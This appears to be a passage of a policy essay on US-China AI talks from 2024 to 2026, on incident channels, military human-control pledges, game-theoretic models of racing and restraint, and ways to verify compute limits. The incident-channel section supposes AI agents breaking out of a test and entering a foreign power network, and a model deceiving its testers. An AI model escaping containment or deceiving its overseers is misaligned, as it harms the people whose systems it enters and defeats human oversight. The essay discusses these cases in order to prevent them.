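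### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Each side described how it handled the risks of AI. The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against US restrictions on their industry. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting and no joint statement.

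After senior officials met in Beijing that August, China said a second round would follow at a suitable time, but the two governments never held one. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of the Tsinghua research centre CISS, called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, given the pace of development and the growing number of incidents.

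The clearest of these statements came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and for prudent, responsible development of military AI. Both governments published this in almost the same words, which makes it hard for either to deny the agreement.

The nuclear statement was newer for China than for the United States, which had made a similar commitment on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It required little of either government, because hardly any leader would want to give up the most important power of the office by letting a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. The statement also covers only that decision. AI could still sort the radar signals and satellite images that reach a president, and a false alarm from such a system could mislead a person who had full control of the decision.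 Both governments also remained free to build AI as capable as they liked, provided they kept it away from the launch order.

### AI returns to the agenda

Trump and Xi announced little about AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists Chinese promises about fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and retaliation against American chip companies, among other trade matters. China's account listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with telecoms fraud and infectious diseases, but recorded no agreement on it.

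Busan still mattered for AI because it produced the trade truce under which the later talks took place. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in a DigiChina forum, describes a pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, especially over chips and rare earths. In his view, the main purpose of the next summit was to reaffirm that pledge, but this did not appear to happen.

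That summit took place in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May records an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, in response to a reporter's question, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date, agenda or list of participants.

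Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society, told the same forum that the subject came back partly because of Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms networks and logistics exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, escalating cyberattacks, and crisis communication.

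The incentive Lee describes is more believable than a general wish for cooperation because it doesn't depend on goodwill. But it is an incentive to get warnings and better defences. Lee also expected Beijing to push ahead with AI agents, because it saw them as a chance to overtake the United States.

The two sides brought different expectations to the preparations. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the September agenda was likely to be topped by the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, the latter presumably a reference to the American complaint about copied models. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, a belief that gives those who hold it little reason to offer concessions. Shortly before Xi's visit, Stan (2026) pointed out that the Beijing summit had produced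 no signed agreement.

### Trade negotiators take over

The first exchange on AI under Trump took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, the report has only one short sentence on AI, which doesn't include what anyone said.

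On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, with He Lifeng and Bessent as the lead officials, according to CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry promised to stay in close communication about follow-up work through the same consultations. The dialogue was the first within these consultations, but officials had already met in Geneva in 2024.

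Putting AI under the trade talks gave more senior officials responsibility for it. A department head led the Chinese side in Geneva, whereas He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and used to run the NDRC, which apparently coordinates AI policy. Bessent was close enough to Trump to get new ideas approved while Trump was publicly dismissing guardrails. The two men could probably deliver an agreement if their presidents wanted one.

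But neither of them regulates AI or tests models, so they would need to bring in people who do before settling anything technical. The arrangement also ties AI to tariffs and chips, and either government could suspend the AI talks to punish the other over trade. Neither had done so by early December, despite the new American rule on rented chips.

### Two results from Washington

Xi's state visit to Washington ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September. Late on Friday night, the White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, and the Chinese State Council confirmed the results on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what each published about AI.

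| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
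| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions agree in substance, which is notable because governments' accounts of the same summit often barely overlap. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) repeats both results and gives November as the date for the next round.

The main difference is the name. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as did Foreign Minister Wang Yi a month later. The American name could mislead readers because the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so a meeting under that name could be entirely about chatbots or deepfakes.

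Both texts promise an exchange of views, but they don't commit the dialogue to producing rules, and they set no date after November. Trump had said publicly before the meeting that he did not expect any move towards guardrails, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

CBS News reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These have a broader purpose than AI, but they would help if an AI system contributed to a dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft.

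### What the incident channel would carry

The channel for AI incidents is the most practical measure the two governments have agreed on, but they have explained very little about it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

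The Washington announcement of 2026 doesn't define which AI incidents must be reported or create a duty to report them, so a government that kept quiet about an AI accident would not clearly be breaking its word. The United States and the Soviet Union made more specific agreements during the Cold War. An annex to their 1963 hotline agreement specified the cable route and the teleprinters at each end. In 1971 they went further and promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

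The channel would probably be most useful if an AI agent from one country attacked a computer system in the other without orders from any government. Suppose an American company's agents broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and got into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick call from Washington, with technical details that helped the company shut the agents out, could prevent retaliation. Bessent seems to have had such cases in mind when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

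Governments would have less reason to report a model that deceived its testers inside a laboratory. The incident would have harmed nobody abroad, and reporting it would reveal how capable the model was and how poorly its developer controlled it. Yet for people who fear a loss of control, such a report would be one of the most valuable warnings a rival could send, because developers in the other country might be about to train a similar model.

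Each government also has to learn of an incident before it can tell the other. China's planned duty to disclose incidents was not yet law, and the US government had scrapped Biden's reporting rule. In the week of the Washington summit, OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up "secure channels" for sharing vulnerabilities and threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This recommendation did not oblige OpenAI to report its own accidents to the US government.

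China also might not answer a call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. A line between the Treasury and a vice premier might work better than one between the armed forces, because those officials speak often. But the balloon case shows that Beijing may see silence as a way to express anger, which would be harmful during a fast-moving AI incident.

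### The missing November round

On 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology.

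The exchange of testing methods was the most promising new item in the speech. It would show each government what the other tests for, and might persuade Chinese regulators to test for dangerous abilities as well as forbidden content. But Bessent said only that he expected it to happen. Neither government is known to have named the methods it would share, and some would be awkward to share because a good test of a model's hacking skills can also help someone improve them.

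It is unclear whether the November round happened. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in the headline of *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) that the two countries had started a new round, but the article relies on the same speech, in which Bessent described work that had begun rather than a completed meeting. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next exchange as due that month. The same passage mentions the Shenzhen summit but no separate meeting on AI.

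The governments had been quick to publicise their other meetings. When a new trade council met by video on Friday 13 November, China's Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) shows. By 5 December, neither government seemed to have announced a similar meeting on AI. Officials may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, met on the sidelines without publicising it, or missed the planned date. Neither government appears to have named new leaders for the round, so He Lifeng and Bessent, who led the talks in September, remain the only known heads.

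The incident channel was also unfinished in mid-autumn. According to Sputnik, Bessent said in his speech that Washington and Beijing were setting it up. There has been no public sign since then that anyone has tested or used it. The governments could be keeping a working line secret, but they would have good reason to announce its opening, because a hotline is partly meant to reassure people.

### Shenzhen, according to each side

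Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. Trump did not define the guardrails. He said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it.

This was a small change from September, when Trump expected no guardrails. But he spoke against robust regulation on the same day, so he evidently did not mean much by the phrase. He may only have been renaming the incident channel and the military understanding. Until someone publishes a list of the guardrails, nobody can check whether either country is keeping to them.

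Bessent was more specific the next day in a CNBC interview, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He then said AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

These promises differ because a rule on any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target, while a rule on launching major operations would let a general order the attack and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines. "Involved" is also vague, and could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button when the software recommends it. Bessent repeated the narrower version when he defended the agreement, so it is the safer guide to what the presidents discussed.

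The Chinese record of the meeting is short. Caixin's headline was that China and the United States should ensure AI always stays under human control, which Xi had also said in Washington. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together. Beijing does not appear to have published anything that matches "minimum guardrails" or Bessent's account of military action.

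The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement of 2024, but the public evidence for it is much weaker. In Lima, both governments published the same commitment within hours. The public evidence for Shenzhen is a television interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent, who has no authority over weapons. He may well have described the conversation accurately, and his account is consistent with Xi's general position on human control. But if China's armed forces later gave an AI system more freedom, the United States would have no Chinese text of the understanding to cite.

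### No limits on development

The agreements fall into three groups. A fourth group, limits on development, is empty.

| Group | Item | Who has confirmed it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Government dialogue on AI | Both governments | One known exchange under Trump, on 20 September |
| Communication | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Agreed, with no sign that it works yet |
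| Communication | Faster work on military crisis communications | Both governments | Under way, and not specific to AI |
| Military use | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments | A political statement from 2024 |
| Military use | Humans involved in major military action | Bessent | No published text |
| Testing methods | Exchange of practices for testing models before release | Bessent | An expectation |
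| Limits on development | None | – | – |

"Minimum guardrails" could belong to any of the groups, depending on what Trump meant. They are unlikely to limit development, because Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

China has not publicly asked for such a limit either. Wang Yi came closest to proposing joint rules on 23 October, when he met two American visitors. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes him as wanting the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Such rules might include limits, but Wang did not suggest any. The proposal also conflicted with Trump's opposition to global rules.

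Testing before release is the item that could most easily become a limit. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but pointed out that it works only after something has gone wrong. Abiri sees what developers must do before releasing a powerful system as the natural next subject. If both countries required the same test and barred the release of any model that failed it, that would be a real restriction, but companies could still train the model and use it internally.

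### Groundwork or empty form

Some analysts think the talks are valuable even without limits. CBS News reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts welcomed working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote after the Beijing summit that it had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, made a more modest case for the new trade and investment boards in the DigiChina forum, writing that regular negotiations might not create trust but could make surprise attacks on the truce less likely. The same could be true of regular talks on AI.

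Triolo wanted the governments to go further, and suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of powerful models, so that both countries could strengthen their critical infrastructure. This would address the Chinese fear that Lee described and give Beijing a practical benefit from cooperating. But it would also require Washington to help a rival find weaknesses in that rival's networks, which is hard to imagine from an administration that was tightening its chip rules.

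Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the US and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the same article thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but said modest steps could lead to closer diplomacy.

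The record so far supports those who expected the two governments to talk more about AI but doubted they would agree to limit it. Within five months of the Beijing summit, they had held an exchange between senior officials and published matching promises, which is more than they did after Geneva. But even a government determined to win the race would want a hotline, to avoid a war over a runaway program, so agreeing to one is weak evidence that a government is willing to slow down. An agreed definition of an incident, or a joint test whose results both sides published, would show more commitment, because either would require a government to reveal things it would prefer to hide.

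Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce, and mentions no plans to discuss AI there. The truce still matters to the AI talks because they take place within the trade consultations and could easily stop if those broke down.

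## Could either side trust the other's promise to hold back?

If Washington or Beijing promised to limit dangerous AI, the other would have little reason to rely on the promise alone, because a government that intended to race could make the same promise. The promise would be more believable if the government making it also did something that a racing government would avoid, or let outsiders inspect its data centres. Inspections of large, known data centres could start fairly soon, but inspectors would struggle to find small, hidden ones.

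### A game with two choices

Suppose each government must either hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| Its own choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Both sides do best if they both hold back. A side that races while the other holds back does slightly worse, because it gains a lead but also a dangerous technology. The worst outcome for either side is to hold back while the other races.

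Let *p* be the chance that the other government holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is more than one half. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent does better on average by racing (1.8 against 1.6), even though it would prefer that both held back. Distrust is therefore enough to start a race in this game. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

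If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is always one more than the 4*p* from holding back. A government then does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise is useless unless something else changes the payoffs, such as a good chance of catching a cheat.

### Which game are they playing?

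Much of the dispute about slowing AI is over how much a country would gain by racing while its rival holds back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger while loss of control over AI is a future one. In the model, each country cares about its capability relative to its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses.

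People who fear a loss of control reply that an uncontrollable AI would also harm the country that built it. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control and 0 if it doesn't. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With a 40 per cent chance, it is worth 3, which gives the stag hunt in the table. Two advisers who agree about China's intentions could therefore give a president opposite advice if they disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

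The game also changes if one country is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. It varies how bad each government thinks the catastrophe would be, how far apart the countries are and how much the winner gains. In the model, both countries race when they are nearly level and fear each other's lead more than the catastrophe, and both pause when they fear the catastrophe enough. Under some conditions in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

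Their model has one more outcome that is awkward for advocates of a pause. The side in the lead may hold back because it fears catastrophe, while the follower, which fears it less, sees a chance to overtake and races. So it isn't enough for only Washington or only Beijing to fear superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what the Politburo believes.

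Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two competing companies, and think it might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the most capable system gets ahead of safety research. The companies only race if the risk is low, and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do.

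Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a company that can hide its best system can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Both countries have this problem, because China's registration rules have a gap and Biden's reporting requirement has ended.

### How much a signal should change a belief

In the stag hunt, a government needs to believe that the other government is more likely than not to reciprocate. Suppose it starts by putting the chance at 30 per cent (these numbers are illustrative too). Of 100 possible governments it could be facing, 30 would answer restraint with restraint and 70 would not.

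The other government now makes a statement about keeping AI under human control. If 90 per cent of willing governments and 70 per cent of unwilling ones would say this, then 27 willing and 49 unwilling governments would make the statement. The chance that this one is willing is 27 out of 76, or about 36 per cent. That is higher than before, but still below one half, so racing remains the better choice.

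Suppose the government instead does something that 50 per cent of willing governments would do but only 10 per cent of unwilling ones. That leaves 15 of the 30 willing governments and 7 of the 70 unwilling ones, so the chance that the government is willing rises to 15 out of 22, or about 68 per cent. Holding back is now the better choice. Many willing governments would not take such a step, but those that did would be easier to distinguish from unwilling ones.

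If a government has a clear opportunity to take a step that requires sacrifice and doesn't, the other side should lower its estimate that the government is willing to hold back, from 30 per cent to about 19 with these numbers. Repeating statements that require little sacrifice is a poor substitute. Four such statements would raise the estimate to about 54 per cent if each were independent evidence, but when one leadership repeats itself in a speech, a plan and a technical framework, the first statement provides most of the evidence.

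Nobody knows the real percentages, so people can read the same Chinese document and draw different conclusions. A signal is stronger evidence of willingness to hold back if an unwilling government would be unlikely to send it. Almost any government would say that humans should control AI. An order to keep the weights of a leading Chinese model private would be better evidence, since China would lose customers and influence, though a racing government might also want to keep a good hacking tool to itself. Letting foreign inspectors into a leading laboratory's data centre would be stronger evidence still, because it would be harder to attribute to another motive.

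### Tied hands and sunk costs

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly: sinking costs and tying hands. A leader sinks costs by paying at the start, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish the leader for breaking it.

A sunk cost is good evidence that a government will keep its promise only if a dishonest government would be less willing to pay it. By this standard, China's spending on WAICO is weak evidence. The heavy spending on test facilities that CSET counts as a costly signal is somewhat better evidence, but a government racing to build more advanced AI would also want to know what its models can do.

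Tying hands has an advantage in principle, because a government that keeps its word is not punished. But Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this works much better for threats than for promises of restraint. Voters often punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but they seldom mind when a leader breaks a promise to accommodate a rival, and some experiments find no penalty for breaking such a promise.

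AI may be a partial exception in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A president who promised to slow it and then raced might lose votes for it. Xi faces no election, and WAICO's members mostly want faster access to AI, so they would be unlikely to punish China for failing to slow down.

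American promises have a different weakness, which is that a later president may not keep them. Fearon, as Yoder recounts, doubted that leaders can commit themselves far into the future, because leaders and circumstances change. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether a promise from Trump would last under the next president.

Honest governments may also avoid the most convincing signals because they are dangerous to send. A country that opened its data centres would show a rival where they were and how they worked. If the rival then raced, the honest country would be worse off than if it had sent no signal.

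### The country that is behind

A country in second place has a selfish reason to want the leader to slow down, so its calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence that it would slow down itself. Yoder argues more broadly that rising powers have good reason to cooperate while they are weak, whatever they intend, because hostility might provoke a stronger state into stopping their rise. In the early 2000s, China's cooperation with American-led institutions helped it avoid containment and keep growing, so American observers could not tell whether the cooperation would last.

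The argument applies to AI because Chinese developers are some months behind American ones. If Beijing called for a general slowdown, an American official should expect that a Chinese government unwilling to hold back would often make the same call, and should raise the 70 per cent in the example to reflect that.

However, Beijing hasn't called for a slowdown, and in September 2026 it rejected a call for one. As the follower, China would gain if the United States stopped alone, but a joint freeze would keep it in second place. Dario Amodei's proposal looked even worse from Beijing because, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he asked Washington in the same essay to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause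 shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Beijing's refusal was bad for the prospects of a slowdown on those terms, but it was at least candid, since a purely cynical follower would have endorsed the plan and kept building.

By the same test, an American government that really held back would send a strong signal, because the leader gives up more by stopping. Being ahead is not itself evidence of restraint, though. Leaders can also propose a self-serving form of restraint, in which everyone freezes in place while they are in front and the country behind is denied the best chips. Chinese officials have as much reason to discount that proposal as Americans have to discount a Chinese call for the leader to stop.

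Yoder also observes that a dominant state has probably already shown its preferences, because it faced the fewest constraints at the height of its power. By that standard, American intentions are easier to read than Chinese ones, but they are discouraging. The United States could have slowed down at less risk than China could, and Trump said it would not.

A short American pause might be less dangerous than the 0 in the table implies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leader and a follower that learns partly from the leader's work. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it and slows down as it gets closer. Gan borrows an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a leader six months ahead could stop for about 12 months before the follower caught up. That would require about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress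 to come from the leader's work.

Nobody has measured that share for Chinese developers. If it is high, Washington could send a costly signal by pausing for a few months, see what Beijing did, and restart with most of its lead intact. If it is low, the pause would quickly use up Washington's already short lead.

### What inspectors could check

Verification can replace some of the missing trust, because a government that can see what its rival is doing has less need to guess its intentions. The existing understandings do not include verification. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how even the promise of human control would work.

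Most proposals focus on AI chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive, specialised and hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides monitoring into tracking new chips, watching the chips in known data centres and finding hidden chips.

A chip registry would record each new chip from the factory to the data centre. For now, few companies would have to cooperate. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. But China is working hard to make its own chips, so a registry would also need access to Chinese factories. It would also miss some existing chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies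 that own them. Another 1.1 million have Chinese owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified.

Officials could check the registry without visiting every site. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which they could not do if they had smuggled the chips to someone else. It also proposes measuring how quickly a chip answers a trusted server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast enough answer proves that the chip is near the server. These methods are meant for enforcing US export controls but could later help verify an agreement with China.

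Data-centre inspection is the most familiar method, because nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but warns that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot watch a site continuously. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about inspections because physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. But inspectors may see things the host wants to hide. Gan cites research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare partly because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

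With on-chip mechanisms, each chip would keep a secure record of its own work, which inspectors could analyse without seeing the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think this could eventually give the clearest view of what chips are doing. This approach also raises the hardest problem of trust, since each government would suspect a hidden back door in any chip the other had designed or made. It might also require replacing some existing chips.

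Inspectors could monitor a large training run by attaching devices to the cables between chips and measuring the electricity the chips use. The developer would declare what it had trained. Inspectors would repeat small parts of the training on a computer that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. They would also add up the declared work and compare it with the power consumed. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work.

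Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices needed do not exist yet. They expect a determined state could get around the chip-based and cable-based methods until these are developed and tested much further. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin sooner. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and an employee who exposed a secret state project would take an enormous risk.

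### Hidden sites, better algorithms and open weights

A perfect record of declared data centres would not help if the important training took place elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A site with a tenth of that computing power has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with a hundredth fits into a 12-metre container. If a government concealed its work, inspectors could not rule out even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

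Random inspections could catch some projects that satellites miss. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a cheat who hides 16 chips at each of 130 ordinary sites, behind the electricity meters of larger users. The United States has about 235,000 sites that could host that many chips. Fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would still give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 130 before a two-year training run finished, and finding one might be enough to expose the project. That would be a small workload for a national inspectorate, but a lot of unannounced visits to American factories by inspectors answering partly to Beijing.

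Better algorithms steadily weaken all of these methods, because they let developers reach the same level of skill with less computing power. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare already differ a thousandfold on where the danger begins, with proposed bans on training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. Any limit would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

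Some researchers would therefore restrict the research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this alongside limits on training, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance but leaves open which research to ban. Ideas can be developed without large, visible facilities, so restrictions on research would be harder to verify than a limit on chips. They would also intrude much more on scientists.

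Open weights make cheating easier, because someone with a capable model can improve it instead of training a new one. The 2025 draft agreement accounts for this by setting its limit for further training at 10²³ calculations, a tenth of its limit for a new model. The lower limit is sensible, but copies of models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are already on computers that inspectors will never find.

| Method | Secret sites | More efficient algorithms | Open weights |
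|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Misses chips that disappeared before it began | A few lawfully owned chips may become enough | Tracks chips, not copies of a model |
| Data-centre inspection | Reaches only places inspectors know or guess | Many more sites need visits | Cannot recall copies held elsewhere |
| On-chip mechanisms | Older or secretly made chips may lack them | A limit on the size of a run lets more dangerous runs through | Some models run on chips outside the scheme |
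| Monitoring of training runs | Covers only data centres with the devices installed | Dangerous runs may fall below the limit | Improving an existing model takes less computing than training a new one |

### How often inspectors would have to catch a cheat

An agreement can still be useful despite these gaps, because inspectors can deter cheating without catching every case. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a government gets 4 if both sides hold back and 5 if it races while its rival holds back. If the rival notices the cheating in time, it starts racing too, and the cheating government gets 1. Cheating is therefore worse on average than holding back if the chance of being caught in time is above one quarter.

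Gan gets a similar answer from a fuller model, in which a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. A country will also sign only if its gains from the agreement outweigh the burden of monitoring. But with a 32 per cent chance of detection, a government that cheated anyway would escape timely detection about two times in three. Someone who thinks a single secret superintelligence could kill everyone would want a much higher chance of detection.

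The agreement also becomes harder to enforce as time passes. In Gan's model, the supply of chips keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheat could catch up with the frozen leader. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who took ten months to detect cheating would therefore be too late once the pause had lasted a year. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 if those costs are halved. China's progress in chip-making would also make an agreement harder to enforce, because a follower that was just as far behind but had as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start.

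Washington and Beijing would therefore do well to develop verification tools before they need them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work on tests of AI models' chemical, biological or nuclear skills could leak sensitive national security information. Working together on a sealed power meter or cable monitor looks safer, because it would teach neither side much about building a stronger model. The two sides would need to build such devices together, since neither would trust one that the other had built alone.

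*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an international group, argues that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate. A trial could begin by installing verification devices for a few ageing chips in one data centre in each country, where there would be little worth stealing. Even a government that meant to race might agree to this, so its response to a request to install the same devices where it trains its best models would be better evidence of its intentions.

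## Did concerned researchers come to expect Chinese reciprocity?

By late 2026 many prominent people who feared an AI catastrophe wanted the United States to seek a deal with China, but few had predicted that Beijing would accept one. The clearest forecast came from the AI Futures Project, whose staff put the chance of their proposed deal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. The best-known changes of mind in 2026 happened because AI had become more alarming, and had little to do with anything China had said.

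People in this debate often argue for one of three claims as if it were another.

| Claim | What would support it | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| China would reciprocate | Chinese limits on dangerous AI, or a firm offer to match American ones | Slowing down first and waiting for China to follow |
| China might reciprocate | Signs that its leaders fear the danger and would gain from a deal | Negotiating, and developing ways to check an agreement |
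| The United States should ask in any case | Reasons to think that asking costs little and racing is very dangerous | Making a conditional offer, whatever the odds |

Someone who doubts that China would agree to mutual restraint can still think the United States should propose it, because a refusal would leave the United States no worse off. But the United States could justify stopping first and relying on China to follow only if China would reciprocate.

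### Researchers who saw grounds for hope

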